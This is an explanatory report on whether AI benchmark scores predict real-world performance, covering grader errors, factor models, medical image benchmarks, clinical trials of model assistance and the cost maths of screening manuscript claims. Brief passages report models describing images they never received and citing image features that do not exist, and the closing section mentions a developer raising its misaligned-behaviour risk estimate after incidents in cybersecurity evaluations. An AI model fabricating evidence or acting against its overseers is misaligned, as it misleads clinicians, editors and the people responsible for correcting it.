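*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that an unvalidated model grader inflated scores on WebArena, a test of web-browsing agents, by 1.4% to 5.2%. Grading errors distort a ranking mainly when they affect some models more than others. Suppose model A's true accuracy is 93% and model B's is 95%, but the grader rejects 1% of A's correct answers and 3% of B's, perhaps because B formats its answers unusually. Both models then score about 92%. People can detect this problem by grading a random sample of each model's answers without knowing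 which model wrote them.

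## Whether scores predict performance on other tests and in use

A benchmark with correct labels and a fair grader still measures performance on only one set of items. People usually want to know how a model will do on something else, such as another test of the same ability or a journal editor's daily work.

Tests that seem to measure the same ability can rank models quite differently. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) assembled 30 medical benchmarks, some with answers that a program can check and the rest with open-ended tasks graded by other models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the checkable set but eighth of 12 on the open-ended set, while GPT-5.2 came fifth on the checkable set and first on the open-ended one. OpenAI models helped to grade the open-ended tasks, which may have favoured GPT-5.2, though a Gemini model also graded many of them. Conversely, Desai and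 colleagues found that reasoning tests rank models in much the same order as knowledge tests, despite their different names.

### How a latent factor model works

Psychologists use latent factor models to estimate how many abilities lie behind a set of test scores. The basic equation is

x = Lf + e

For one language model, x is the list of its scores and f is the list of its unobserved abilities, called factors. L contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each score depends on each factor. The last term, e, is the part of each score specific to a single test, such as the effect of confusing wording. Researchers observe only x and estimate the rest from how scores vary together across many models.

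Suppose two mathematics tests load at 0.8 and 0.7 on one factor, and a geography quiz loads at 0.9 on another, unrelated factor. With standardised scores, the two mathematics tests should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and neither should correlate with the quiz. If all three correlate strongly, the factor model needs a factor that they share.

The mathematics doesn't determine what each factor represents. Researchers can also mix the factors and adjust the loadings to match without changing their product, Lf, so several sets of "abilities" may fit the same scores equally well.

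### Separating model size from ability

Kearns fitted factor models to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The data cover 4,395 models and 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as tracking shuffled objects and detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that the model's parameter count could predict.

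An ordinary model with five factors attributed 72% of the shared variance to just one of them. Models' scores on this factor rose with size (R² = 0.47), and Kearns argues that it is a stand-in for size, not an ability. His alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly:

f = w log n + u

x′ = Lf + e

Here n is the number of parameters, w determines how quickly each ability grows with size, and u is the part of each ability that size doesn't explain. The transformed score x′ is essentially log[(x − c)/(1 − x)], where c is the chance level. This transformation corrects for guessing and lets ability keep rising while accuracy levels off near 100%. In this model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

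Kearns's own comparison suggests that transforming the scores, rather than adding the size term as he argues, exposed the dominant factor as an illusion. A version with transformed scores and no size term gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). Adding the size term improved two measures that weigh fit against complexity, but the version without it fitted slightly better overall.

Kearns then tested how well the estimated abilities predict results on a new task. He held out one task at a time and estimated abilities from the other 18. He used the 80% of models that did worst on the held-out task to learn how these abilities relate to scores on it, and then predicted the scores of the top 20%.

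| Method | Average squared error (transformed scores) |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling laws, a rival method that doesn't model test-specific error | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model predicted performance better than model size alone on all 19 tasks, so results on other tests are much more informative than a parameter count. Its lead over the rival method is not statistically significant (p = 0.64). One task accounts for about 70% of that lead, and without it the averages are 0.89 and 0.99. A paired comparison of the published errors, which is more sensitive, still gives p of about 0.18. The held-out tasks were puzzles from the same benchmark in the same format, which makes them easier to predict than, say, performance on claims about figures.

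### Does one general ability explain most scores?

Ilić and Gignac (2024), whose interpretation Kearns disputes, analysed 591 models from an earlier version of the leaderboard. They found a factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores and called it "artificial general ability", by analogy with the general factor in human intelligence tests. Model size explained only about 25% of the variation in this factor, so the factor can't simply be a measure of size. Even if it correlated perfectly with size, it could still reflect real ability, because larger models may be better at most things.

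*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined 96 configurations of more recent models, all with scores on its 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional or multi-step work. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance. This factor correlated with release date (R² = 0.51), and removing the effect of date lowered its share by 14.9 percentage points. The four work benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

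Yet three factors predicted held-out work scores slightly better than one factor did. With scores scaled to a variance of 1, the squared error was lower by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). When Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, one factor predicted better. Some of the 96 configurations are the same model at different settings, so the true interval may be wider.

A general factor makes any decent benchmark useful for telling strong models from weak ones, but less useful for choosing among the strongest. The average correlation between Zhu's benchmarks was 0.79 across all 96 configurations. For a group of models whose scores are only a third as spread out, the standard correction for restricted range gives a correlation of about 0.39. Zhu left MMMU-Pro out of the main analysis because too few models had scores on it, so his general factor comes entirely from tests without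 images.

### Splitting ability into image, text and combined parts

Item response theory relates a model's latent ability to its chance of answering each question correctly. The probability that a model with ability θ answers correctly is σ(a(θ − b)), where b is the question's difficulty and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The question's discrimination, a, determines how sharply the probability rises with ability.

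Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, extended this to image questions. Each model answers every question with the image and text, with only one of them, and with neither. In the simpler of their two versions, M2IRT, ability and difficulty depend on what the model receives:

θ(s) = θ_base + s_I θ_image + s_T θ_text + s_I s_T θ_cross

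b(s) = b_base − s_I b_image − s_T b_text − s_I s_T b_cross

The switch s_I is 1 when the image is present and 0 otherwise, and s_T works the same way for the text, so the "cross" terms count only when both are present. The fuller version, M3IRT, gives each part of ability its own discrimination. The researchers call b_cross the cross-modal difficulty, but a high value means the question becomes much easier once the model has both inputs.

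In an invented example, a model has a base ability of 1, image and text abilities of 0.5 each and a cross-modal ability of 1. Both questions below have a base difficulty of 4 and a discrimination of 1.

| Question | b_image | b_text | b_cross | Neither | Image only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 5% | 12% | 12% | 95% |
| Has a text shortcut | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 5% | 8% | 73% | 92% |

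Ordinary item response theory uses only results like those in the last column, where the two questions look almost the same.

Uebayashi and colleagues applied the method to 24 models on MMMU, MathVista (mathematics with pictures) and SEED-Bench (general image questions). One MMMU question with a low b_cross could be answered from knowledge of artists alone. The top model on MMMU had high cross-modal ability, while the next two relied mainly on text, so models can rank near the top for different reasons.

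The researchers also mixed in an equal number of faulty questions, made by swapping images, texts or both between questions, and had the method pick the most informative ones. On MMMU, M2IRT needed 3% of the mixed set to produce a ranking that correlated at 0.9 with the original ranking. When the methods selected half of the set, 24% of the selected questions were faulty, compared with about 50% for random selection.

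This shows that a small selection of questions can reproduce MMMU's ranking, but not that the ranking measures cross-modal reasoning. The original MMMU also contains shortcuts, which affect the ranking that the selection was meant to reproduce. Many of the artificial faults make a question unanswerable rather than giving it a shortcut. The new statistical models predicted individual answers about as well as ordinary item response theory did. Their equations also set no minimum probability of a correct answer to account for lucky guesses, although all the questions are multiple choice.

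A comparison with human answers was inconclusive. Nine crowd workers answered 200 questions from each benchmark when given different parts of the input. The correlation between b_cross and how much the workers gained from having both inputs was 0.35 on SEED-Bench, 0.08 on MMMU and −0.16 on MathVista. But the workers answered only 41% of the MMMU questions and 23% of the MathVista questions correctly, so their answers are a poor standard for those two benchmarks. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) proposes a related method that uses features of the questions as well as the pattern of right and wrong answers.

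### From public scores to hidden tests and real outcomes

Removing a benchmark's flaws doesn't necessarily make it a better predictor. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared commonsense tests with their repaired versions and found that the repairs did not substantially improve predictions of performance on other tasks. The repairs also mostly preserved the ranking of models, which can happen when a flaw inflates every model's score.

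*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) compares public and hidden rankings from a 149-team contest for AI agents. The correlation was 0.69 on the planning track (20 entries, approximate 95% interval 0.36 to 0.87) and −0.13 on the execution track (13 entries, −0.64 to 0.45). Both intervals are wide. The paper's conclusion that aggregate scores don't predict what users would see in deployment is too strong, because the planning rankings carried over fairly well and the hidden evaluation was itself a test, not deployment.

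*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested how well language models could predict which ventures would raise the most money, before the results were known. Models with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) made better predictions. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with an increase of about 0.15 in the correlation between predicted and actual funds. Scores on MMLU-Pro and the programming test LiveCodeBench had no statistically significant association with this correlation. HLE scores were therefore related to performance on a practical task despite the test's many wrong labels, though perhaps only because HLE measured general ability better than the other two tests.

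### Stress tests of medical benchmarks

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examined six models and six medical image benchmarks. Its main tests used questions based on cases from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. The table shows how each change affected GPT-5's accuracy.

| Change | Questions | Before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove images, JAMA | 1,141 | 86.6% → 82.9% |
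| Remove images, NEJM | 743 | 80.9% → 67.6% |
| Remove images from NEJM questions that clinicians agreed need them | 175 | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| Shuffle the options, without images | 175 | 37.7% → 32.0% |
| Shuffle the options, with images | 175 | 66.3% → 70.9% |
| Replace all wrong options with unrelated ones, without images | 175 | 37.7% → 20.0% |
| Replace all wrong options with unrelated ones, with images | 175 | 66.3% → 90.9% |
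| Swap the image so that a different option is correct | 40 | 83.3% → 51.7% |

The most informative result came from replacing the wrong options with ones unrelated to the question. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy then fell to chance, so the original options must have contained clues to the answer.

The shuffling result is weaker. After shuffling, GPT-5 got 10 fewer questions right without images and 8 more right with them. Changes of similar size in opposite directions could be ordinary variation between runs.

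GPT-5 still chose the new correct option about half the time after image swaps, so it often responded to the new image. Gu and colleagues interpret the drop after the swaps as a failure to revise answers, but they acknowledge that the replacement images may have been harder to interpret. In a sixth test, asking for step-by-step reasoning usually lowered accuracy, and a manual review found correct answers justified by image features that didn't exist.

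Three board-certified clinicians also rated each benchmark from 1 to 3 on ten criteria. Five covered reasoning, such as the number of steps and the need for clinical context, and five covered vision, such as the amount of detail a reader must notice. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was good, ranging from 0.67 to 0.90 across criteria. NEJM required a lot of both reasoning and vision. JAMA required reasoning, but its questions could often be answered from the text alone. VQA-RAD depended on the images but required little inference, and OmniMedVQA rated low on both reasoning and vision. Averaging scores across these benchmarks would therefore combine several abilities under the name "medical image understanding".

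These results make a score weaker evidence of a model's ability. They can't show how a model performs in a clinic, because no clinician used the models to treat patients.

### People working with a model

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a 2026 trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, measured use more directly by giving written medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public in Britain. Participants had to name relevant conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

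The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they were given the full scenario directly. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases and did worse than the control group. The model users and the control group did about equally well at choosing a course of action.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because users had left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete. Users then did not include many of the models' correct suggestions in their final answers, which reduced accuracy further.

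Neither of two tests without human participants predicted these results well. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and found that the models' accuracy on them was largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. They also replaced the participants with simulated users, who named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The MedQA comparison is noisy because there were only about 24 questions, on average, for each of the ten scenarios. The trial also included only three models, too few to show whether models with higher benchmark scores give more useful advice.

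Doctors gained much more from a language model in one trial than in another. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with a model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a later trial with 70 clinicians, in which the clinician and the model each gave an independent diagnosis and the model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when the model gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave it second, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The model alone scored 90%. Using the model closed about an eighth of the gap between unaided doctors and the model in the 2024 trial, and about half to two-thirds of it in the later one. The trials used different models and cases, so the workflow may not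 explain all of the difference.

Two studies of rare diseases also found gains. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% for mid-level physicians and from 59% to 83% for senior ones. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that 28 physicians improved on five cases and that differences between experience levels disappeared. Both studies showed physicians the same cases twice, so some of the gain may come from the second look.

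How a model presents its advice also matters, and a benchmark that scores only the final answer would not measure this. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of radiology cases, the model's standard output raised physicians' accuracy by 5.0 points (95% interval: −1.8 to 11.8), and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0). Neither gain is clearly different from zero, but physicians who received advice did better overall than those who didn't, and the format had a large effect.

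### What would establish criterion validity for claim verification

The medical trials are only indirect evidence about checking scientific claims. An editor can give a model the whole paper, so incomplete information should be less of a problem than it was for patients. But the editor may still ignore a correct warning from the model or accept a wrong one.

A more direct test would give models a mix of correct claims and mistakes that authors have confirmed in their own manuscripts. It would measure whether models with higher benchmark scores find more of the mistakes and raise fewer false alarms. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) similarly proposes checking medical benchmarks against electronic health records.

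Such a study would need many models. With 10 models, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. With 30, the interval is 0.31 to 0.79. Researchers should also check whether the claim verification score predicts these results better than a general index of ability. If it doesn't, the benchmark adds little for anyone who already knows how strong a model is overall.

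A randomised trial could test whether benchmark scores predict how much a model helps in use. Editors or reviewers would check manuscripts without a model, with a model that scores moderately on the benchmark, or with one that scores highly. The trial would measure the mistakes they catch, their false alarms and the time they take. A trial with only one model could show that the model helps, but not that its benchmark score predicted how much.

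The published results for SciFact, SciVer and SciClaimEval discussed earlier provide neither kind of evidence. They measure only how well people and models agree with the labels. A study of real mistakes would need cases like the two author-confirmed mismatches in *From Prose to Properties*, and it would need hundreds of them to compare models reliably.

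## From a benchmark score to a deployment decision

A high benchmark score justifies deploying a model for a similar task only if several other premises hold. The table lists them for a journal that wants a model to screen the claims in submitted manuscripts.

| Premise | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The score is correct and belongs to the version the journal will use | Audited labels and grading; the model version, prompt and settings behind the score |
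| The model would do about as well on new items of the same kind | A margin of error, and items that the model can't have seen |
| It reaches its verdicts by checking the evidence | Tests with altered evidence, withheld inputs and less obvious errors |
| It handles the journal's manuscripts as well as it handles the benchmark | A test on those manuscripts, with their real mix of claims |
| Using it costs less than the alternatives | Rates of misses and false alarms, the base rate, the cost of each error, and how well reviewers do now |
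| Someone will notice if it stops working | Logs, and regular audits of the claims it lets through |

Benchmark makers can help with the score, its margin of error and the search for shortcuts, but only the journal can find out how well the model works on its own manuscripts, how much harm errors would do there and whether anyone would notice a failure. Schwartz and Waters (2026) argue that leaders usually have to make high-stakes decisions about AI without this local evidence.

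### Screening 1,000 claims

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 accepted 55.9% of the supported claims from *SciVer* and rejected 92.5% of the ordinary refuted ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, its accuracy would be 74.2%.

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 claims, 50 of them unsupported, and the model has the same error rates as on the benchmark. If it flags every claim it rejects, it flags about 46 of the 50 unsupported claims and 419 (44.1%) of the 950 supported ones, so only about one flag in ten is correct. The model passes the other 535 claims, of which about 4 are unsupported.

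In general, if π is the base rate of unsupported claims, t the share of them that the model flags and f the share of sound claims that it flags, the share of flags that are right is

πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

The table repeats the calculation for a base rate of 50% and for o4-mini, which accepted 78.9% of the supported claims and rejected 87.8% of the refuted ones.

| Model | Unsupported claims in 1,000 | Unsupported claims flagged | Sound claims flagged | Flags that are right |
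|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 46 | 419 | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 500 | 463 | 221 | 68% |
| o4-mini | 50 | 44 | 200 | 18% |
| o4-mini | 500 | 439 | 106 | 81% |

GPT-5.4's flags are nearly seven times as likely to be right at the higher base rate, even though the model is the same. At the lower base rate, o4-mini finds about two fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.4 but raises fewer than half as many false alarms.

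When a model flags a claim, the odds that the claim is unsupported are multiplied by t/f, where t is the share of unsupported claims the model flags and f is the share of sound claims it flags. This ratio is 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 4.2 for o4-mini. If 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, the odds before a flag are 1 to 19, so t/f would have to reach 19 for half of the flags to be right. To reach that ratio, a model that catches 92.5% of unsupported claims could flag at most 4.9% of the sound ones.

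Sampling error hardly affects this result. With about 200 supported claims in the test, GPT-5.4's false alarm rate could plausibly be between 37% and 51%, so between 9% and 12% of its flags would be correct. The kind of error that authors make could matter more. o4-mini rejected only 63.4% of Liu and colleagues' harder false claims, so it would catch about 32 of 50 such errors, while GPT-5.4 would catch 44. Newer models may well do better than either, but a journal would need their false alarm and rejection rates to judge them.

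### The cost of a miss and of a false alarm

Let q be the probability that a particular claim is unsupported, C_M the cost of missing an unsupported claim and C_F the cost of a false alarm. Passing the claim has an expected cost of qC_M, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − q)C_F. Flagging is cheaper when

q > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If missing an unsupported claim is 20 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the journal should flag any claim with more than a 1 in 21 chance (4.8%) of being unsupported, and should therefore tolerate many wrong flags.

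At the 5% base rate, a flag from GPT-5.4 raises the probability that a claim is unsupported to 9.9%, and a pass lowers it to 0.7%. Following the model's verdicts makes sense if the threshold lies between these two figures, which means that a miss is between about 9 and 141 times as bad as a false alarm. The journal does better to ignore the flags if the ratio is lower than that, and to check every claim by hand if it is higher.

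The next table gives the total cost for 1,000 claims, with a false alarm costing 1 unit and a miss costing 20. For simplicity, we assume that a person who checks a claim always reaches the right verdict.

| Policy | 5% unsupported | 50% unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Check everything | 950 | 500 |
| Check what GPT-5.4 flags | 494 | 971 |
| Check what o4-mini flags | 322 | 1,326 |

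When few claims are unsupported, o4-mini is the best choice, and GPT-5.4 would be better only if a miss were more than about 93 times as bad as a false alarm. When many are unsupported, GPT-5.4 is better than o4-mini, but checking every claim is better still. Accuracy on a balanced test can't show this, because it is 83.4% for o4-mini and 74.2% for GPT-5.4 regardless of how many of the journal's claims are unsupported or how bad each kind of error is.

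The same problem arises when a model gives each claim a numerical score and the journal has to choose a cutoff. By Bayes' rule, the journal should flag a claim with score s if

P(s | unsupported) / P(s | sound) > (1 − π)C_F / (πC_M)

On a balanced test, the most accurate cutoff flags a claim when its score is more common among unsupported claims than among sound ones, because the test has equal numbers of both and counts both errors equally. If only 5% of claims are unsupported, that cutoff is correct only when a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss is 5 times as harmful, a score has to be 3.8 times as common among unsupported claims as among sound ones before a flag is worthwhile.

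Probabilities need a similar correction. Suppose that, on a balanced test, 90% of the claims with a certain score are unsupported. The odds that such a claim is unsupported are 9 to 1 on the test but 9 to 19 at the journal, so only about 32% of the journal's claims with that score would be unsupported.

Some models return only a verdict. A journal can still make them more or less strict by changing the prompt, as Liu and colleagues did with Gemini, but the journal would have to remeasure both error rates for each prompt.

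### Four uses of the same model

Someone who uses a model as a **reading aid** loses a minute or two to a false alarm. A miss leaves them no worse off than reading the paper without the model, as long as a "supported" verdict doesn't make them read less carefully. A link to the relevant table cell may help this reader more than a better verdict would.

For a **reviewer's assistant**, the main concern is the time reviewers spend checking claims. If each claim takes 5 minutes, checking GPT-5.4's 465 flags takes 39 hours and finds 46 errors, or about 50 minutes per error. Checking all 1,000 claims takes 83 hours and finds 50 errors, or 100 minutes per error. Flags can therefore halve the work per error found even when nine out of ten are wrong. This works only if reviewers keep taking the flags seriously, and studies of use show that people often disregard a model's correct suggestions.

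An **unattended filter** has to meet a much higher standard. Suppose it returns any manuscript with a flagged claim, and each manuscript contains ten claims. GPT-5.4 passes a sound claim with probability 0.559, so if its errors were independent, it would pass only 0.3% of manuscripts whose ten claims were all sound. For o4-mini the figure is 9%. Errors probably cluster within papers, which would raise both figures, but neither model would be usable. To pass 90% of sound manuscripts, a filter could flag only about 1% of sound claims.

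The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, draws the same distinction between assistance and automation. It argues that a system with 90% accuracy may be good enough to help a person but not to act alone. It adds that accuracy doesn't measure how consistent or severe the failures are. If a model always fails on the same kind of claim, a journal can send those claims to a person, but it can't do that if the failures change from run to run.

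In medical image reading, a miss may delay treatment and a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Many of the diseases are rare. If 1 scan in 100 shows a disease, and a model detects 95% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy scans, only 16% of the scans it flags will show the disease. A hospital needs these rates for each condition, measured on its own scans, because an average over many conditions can hide a high miss rate for a dangerous one. It also needs to know that the model uses the scan and not just the patient's history.

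### SciTrue, a system built for readers

*SciTrue* describes a public web tool that checks scientific claims against the literature. It has the same name as the SciClaimEval contest entry but works differently. The user types in a claim and chooses how many articles to consult, up to 15. The system then works through these steps, using GPT-4o:

1. It rewrites an unclear claim as a scientific statement, or asks the user to revise it.
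2. It searches Semantic Scholar, an index of more than 214 million papers, and extracts the most relevant sentence from each article it selects.
3. It judges whether each piece of evidence supports or refutes the claim fully or only under certain conditions, such as in mice or in a small sample. It also notes whether the sentence reports a main finding, background or a limitation.
4. It writes a summary in which every statement links to an article, and concludes that the claim is fully, mostly, partially or not supported.
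5. It splits the claim into parts and shows the source paragraph for each.

Tan, Li and Gahegan compared their system with two search-based assistants on 60 claims written by language models. Each system used five articles per claim, which gave about 300 attributions each. Two annotators with science degrees checked the attributions.

| Annotators' question | SciTrue | GPT-4o with search | Perplexity Sonar Pro |
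|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cited article contain the statement? | 96.7% | 74.8% | 81.0% |
| Does the system recognise context and assumptions? | 95.3% | 54.8% | 51.4% |
| Does the verdict match the summary? | 97.8% | 88.0% | 85.7% |

SciTrue's advantage in attribution is large, but the scoring rules exaggerate some of the other gaps. When an annotator found that an article didn't contain a statement, the form automatically marked the system wrong on context too. The researchers also designed the criteria around features SciTrue was built to provide.

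Even at 96.7% accuracy, an answer that rests on five articles has about a 15% chance of containing at least one wrong attribution, if errors are independent.

The evaluation didn't test whether the verdicts were right about the literature as a whole. A verdict that matches its summary can still be wrong if the search missed the most important trial. The evaluation also provides no miss or false-alarm rates for the journal's calculation. The evidence therefore supports using the tool as a reading aid, where the user can open the source. The developers describe it as a support for expert judgment and peer review, not a replacement. When they had GPT-4.1 repeat the evaluation on ten claims, its ratings correlated only weakly with the annotators' ratings, so an automatic check of the system's output may not be reliable.

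### Missing images and the option to abstain

The *Mirage* study found that a model may describe an image it never received, whereas ordinary software usually reports an error when a file is missing. Suppose a hospital sends 10,000 scans to a model and 1% fail to arrive. If the model answers anyway 90% of the time, a plausible rate given that study, it writes 90 reports on scans it never received. Even if all 90 are wrong, overall accuracy falls by less than a percentage point, so nobody is likely to notice the problem from the average.

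The simplest safeguard is a separate program that checks, before sending a question to the model, that the image file exists, opens and carries the right patient's identifier. This won't catch a scan filed under the wrong name, so evaluators should also submit blank and mismatched images and count how often the model still answers.

Scoring by accuracy penalises a model for refusing to answer, even when a hospital would want it to refuse. When Gu and colleagues withheld the images from medical questions that need them, GPT-5 scored 37.7% and GPT-4o only 3.4%, mainly because GPT-4o often refused to answer. Those refusals would be safer in a clinic.

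Adding "Unknown" to the answer options isn't enough to make a model abstain. When Gu and colleagues replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", accuracy rose by 5 to 8 points. They conclude that the models treated "Unknown" as a wrong answer that was easy to rule out. The size of the gain is consistent with this, because a guesser who never picks "Unknown" chooses among four options instead of five, which raises expected accuracy from 20% to 25%.

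Expected losses can determine when a model should refer a claim to a person. Suppose a human check counts as a loss of 1 unit, passing an unsupported claim as a loss of 20, and rejecting a sound claim without a check as a loss of 10. If q is the probability that a claim is unsupported, passing it has a lower expected loss than checking it when 20q < 1, and rejecting it does when 10(1 − q) < 1. The system should therefore pass claims with less than a 5% chance of being unsupported, reject those above 90% and refer the rest.

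The rule depends on good estimates of q. According to the Princeton researchers, most of the AI agents they tested couldn't predict which tasks they would get right. A journal should therefore estimate q from how often claims with similar scores turned out to be unsupported, not from a model's stated confidence. The journal should also report how many cases the system referred along with its accuracy on the rest, since a system can reach high accuracy by answering only the easy cases.

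### Local tests, staged release and monitoring

A model that leads on a public benchmark may not lead on an organisation's own data. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on MMMU with 89.31%, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5 for Vision* reports that it came tenth on 67 tasks with real-world images, such as counting objects and finding defects, with 50 correct answers. Roboflow, a computer vision company, built this test itself. With so few tasks, the 95% interval for the model's accuracy runs from 63% to 84%, so its exact rank means little. A factory that wants to find defects would learn more by testing the model on a few hundred of its own photographs than from either result.

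A journal can test the model on past manuscripts whose claims reviewers have checked without seeing the model's verdicts. But unsupported claims are rare. If reviewers check 1,000 claims and the model flagged 46 of the 50 they found unsupported, the 95% interval for its detection rate is still 81% to 97%. The journal could insert artificial errors to get more cases, but these may be easier to spot than real ones, as is the case on many benchmarks.

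The next step could be a silent trial, in which the model judges new submissions but editors don't see the results. The journal could then show the model's flags to a few editors, and extend their use only if the error rates remain acceptable. AI developers also release models in stages. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A staged release may reveal common faults in the model, but it provides little evidence about rare faults at a particular journal. If a fault affects 1 claim in 1,000, the model must judge about 3,000 claims for a 95% chance of the fault appearing at least once.

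After release, editors find false alarms when they check the flagged claims, but nobody checks the claims that the model passed. To estimate how many unsupported claims the model missed, the journal has to audit a random sample of the passed claims. If it checks 100 of the 535 claims that GPT-5.4 passed and finds no errors, up to about 3% of them, or 16 claims, could still be unsupported. Lowering that limit to 1% takes a sample of about 300.

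Error rates can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose authors start running the same model on their manuscripts and correct the errors it finds before submitting. The journal would then receive mostly errors that the model misses, and the model's detection rate would fall towards zero.

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) treat monitoring as a necessary complement to tests before release, because those tests mostly take place in controlled settings. From three workshops and 87 papers, they derived six things to monitor: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service is stable, how people interact with the system, its security, its compliance with rules and its large-scale effects. They also found that tested monitoring methods are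 still scarce.

### Official guidance on benchmark scores

NIST published draft guidance on automated benchmarks in January 2026. NIST acknowledges in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives" but considers them particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short.

The following month, NIST's *New Report* on statistical methods distinguished benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. A buyer usually cares about generalized accuracy, but even that covers only questions similar to the benchmark's, which may not resemble the buyer's.

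*Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to define what they are measuring, match real conditions as far as is practical and choose measures that fit the purpose. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, Britain and the European Union. In the paper's example, a company that screens job applicants may care most about not missing strong candidates (recall) or about filtering out weak ones (precision). The paper recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment, and suggests using automated tests as a baseline or screening tool alongside periodic human review.

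The document doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an organisation that follows all its advice will have a sound score but no rule for deciding whether to deploy. The network also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning the results carry over to real conditions.

NIST has since started to address other kinds of evidence. Its August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method for building assessments around an organisation's own goals. In November, the agency opened a consultation on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is about measuring how much AI improves what people can do. Another NIST programme withholds its test data from models until they are tested and will start with models that process images, according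 to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Withholding the data should reduce contamination, but a hidden test can still differ from the work a journal does.

### What developers report

Developers publish scores in launch announcements and in system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what risks they found. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. A perfect score shows that a test has no items left that are difficult for the model, but it doesn't show that the model has mastered the skill. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 42.4% on ExploitGym, although both test whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks.

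OpenAI also built a newer version of ExploitBench from vulnerabilities dated June to August 2026, because Astra's training data might have included the older ones. OpenAI ran the original tests without the public version's safeguards. That is sensible for estimating how dangerous a model could be, but the scores don't apply to the product that customers get.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology. Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards, and only a few trusted partners can use it. A microbiology journal that relied on a score for Mythos 5 might find that Fable 5 declines to assess some of its manuscripts.

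A model's score can also depend on how much computation it uses. Vals AI ran Fable 5 at maximum effort, so a customer who chooses a cheaper setting may get worse results. The International Network advises evaluators to report such settings. It also advises them to name the company that hosts the model, because the same model's capabilities can differ materially between hosts.

Developers qualify some of their results. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The warning is about tests of whether the model behaves as intended, but it applies equally to claim verification. In a later system card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after incidents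 during cybersecurity evaluations, so events outside the planned measurements changed its judgment.

### What benchmarks do well

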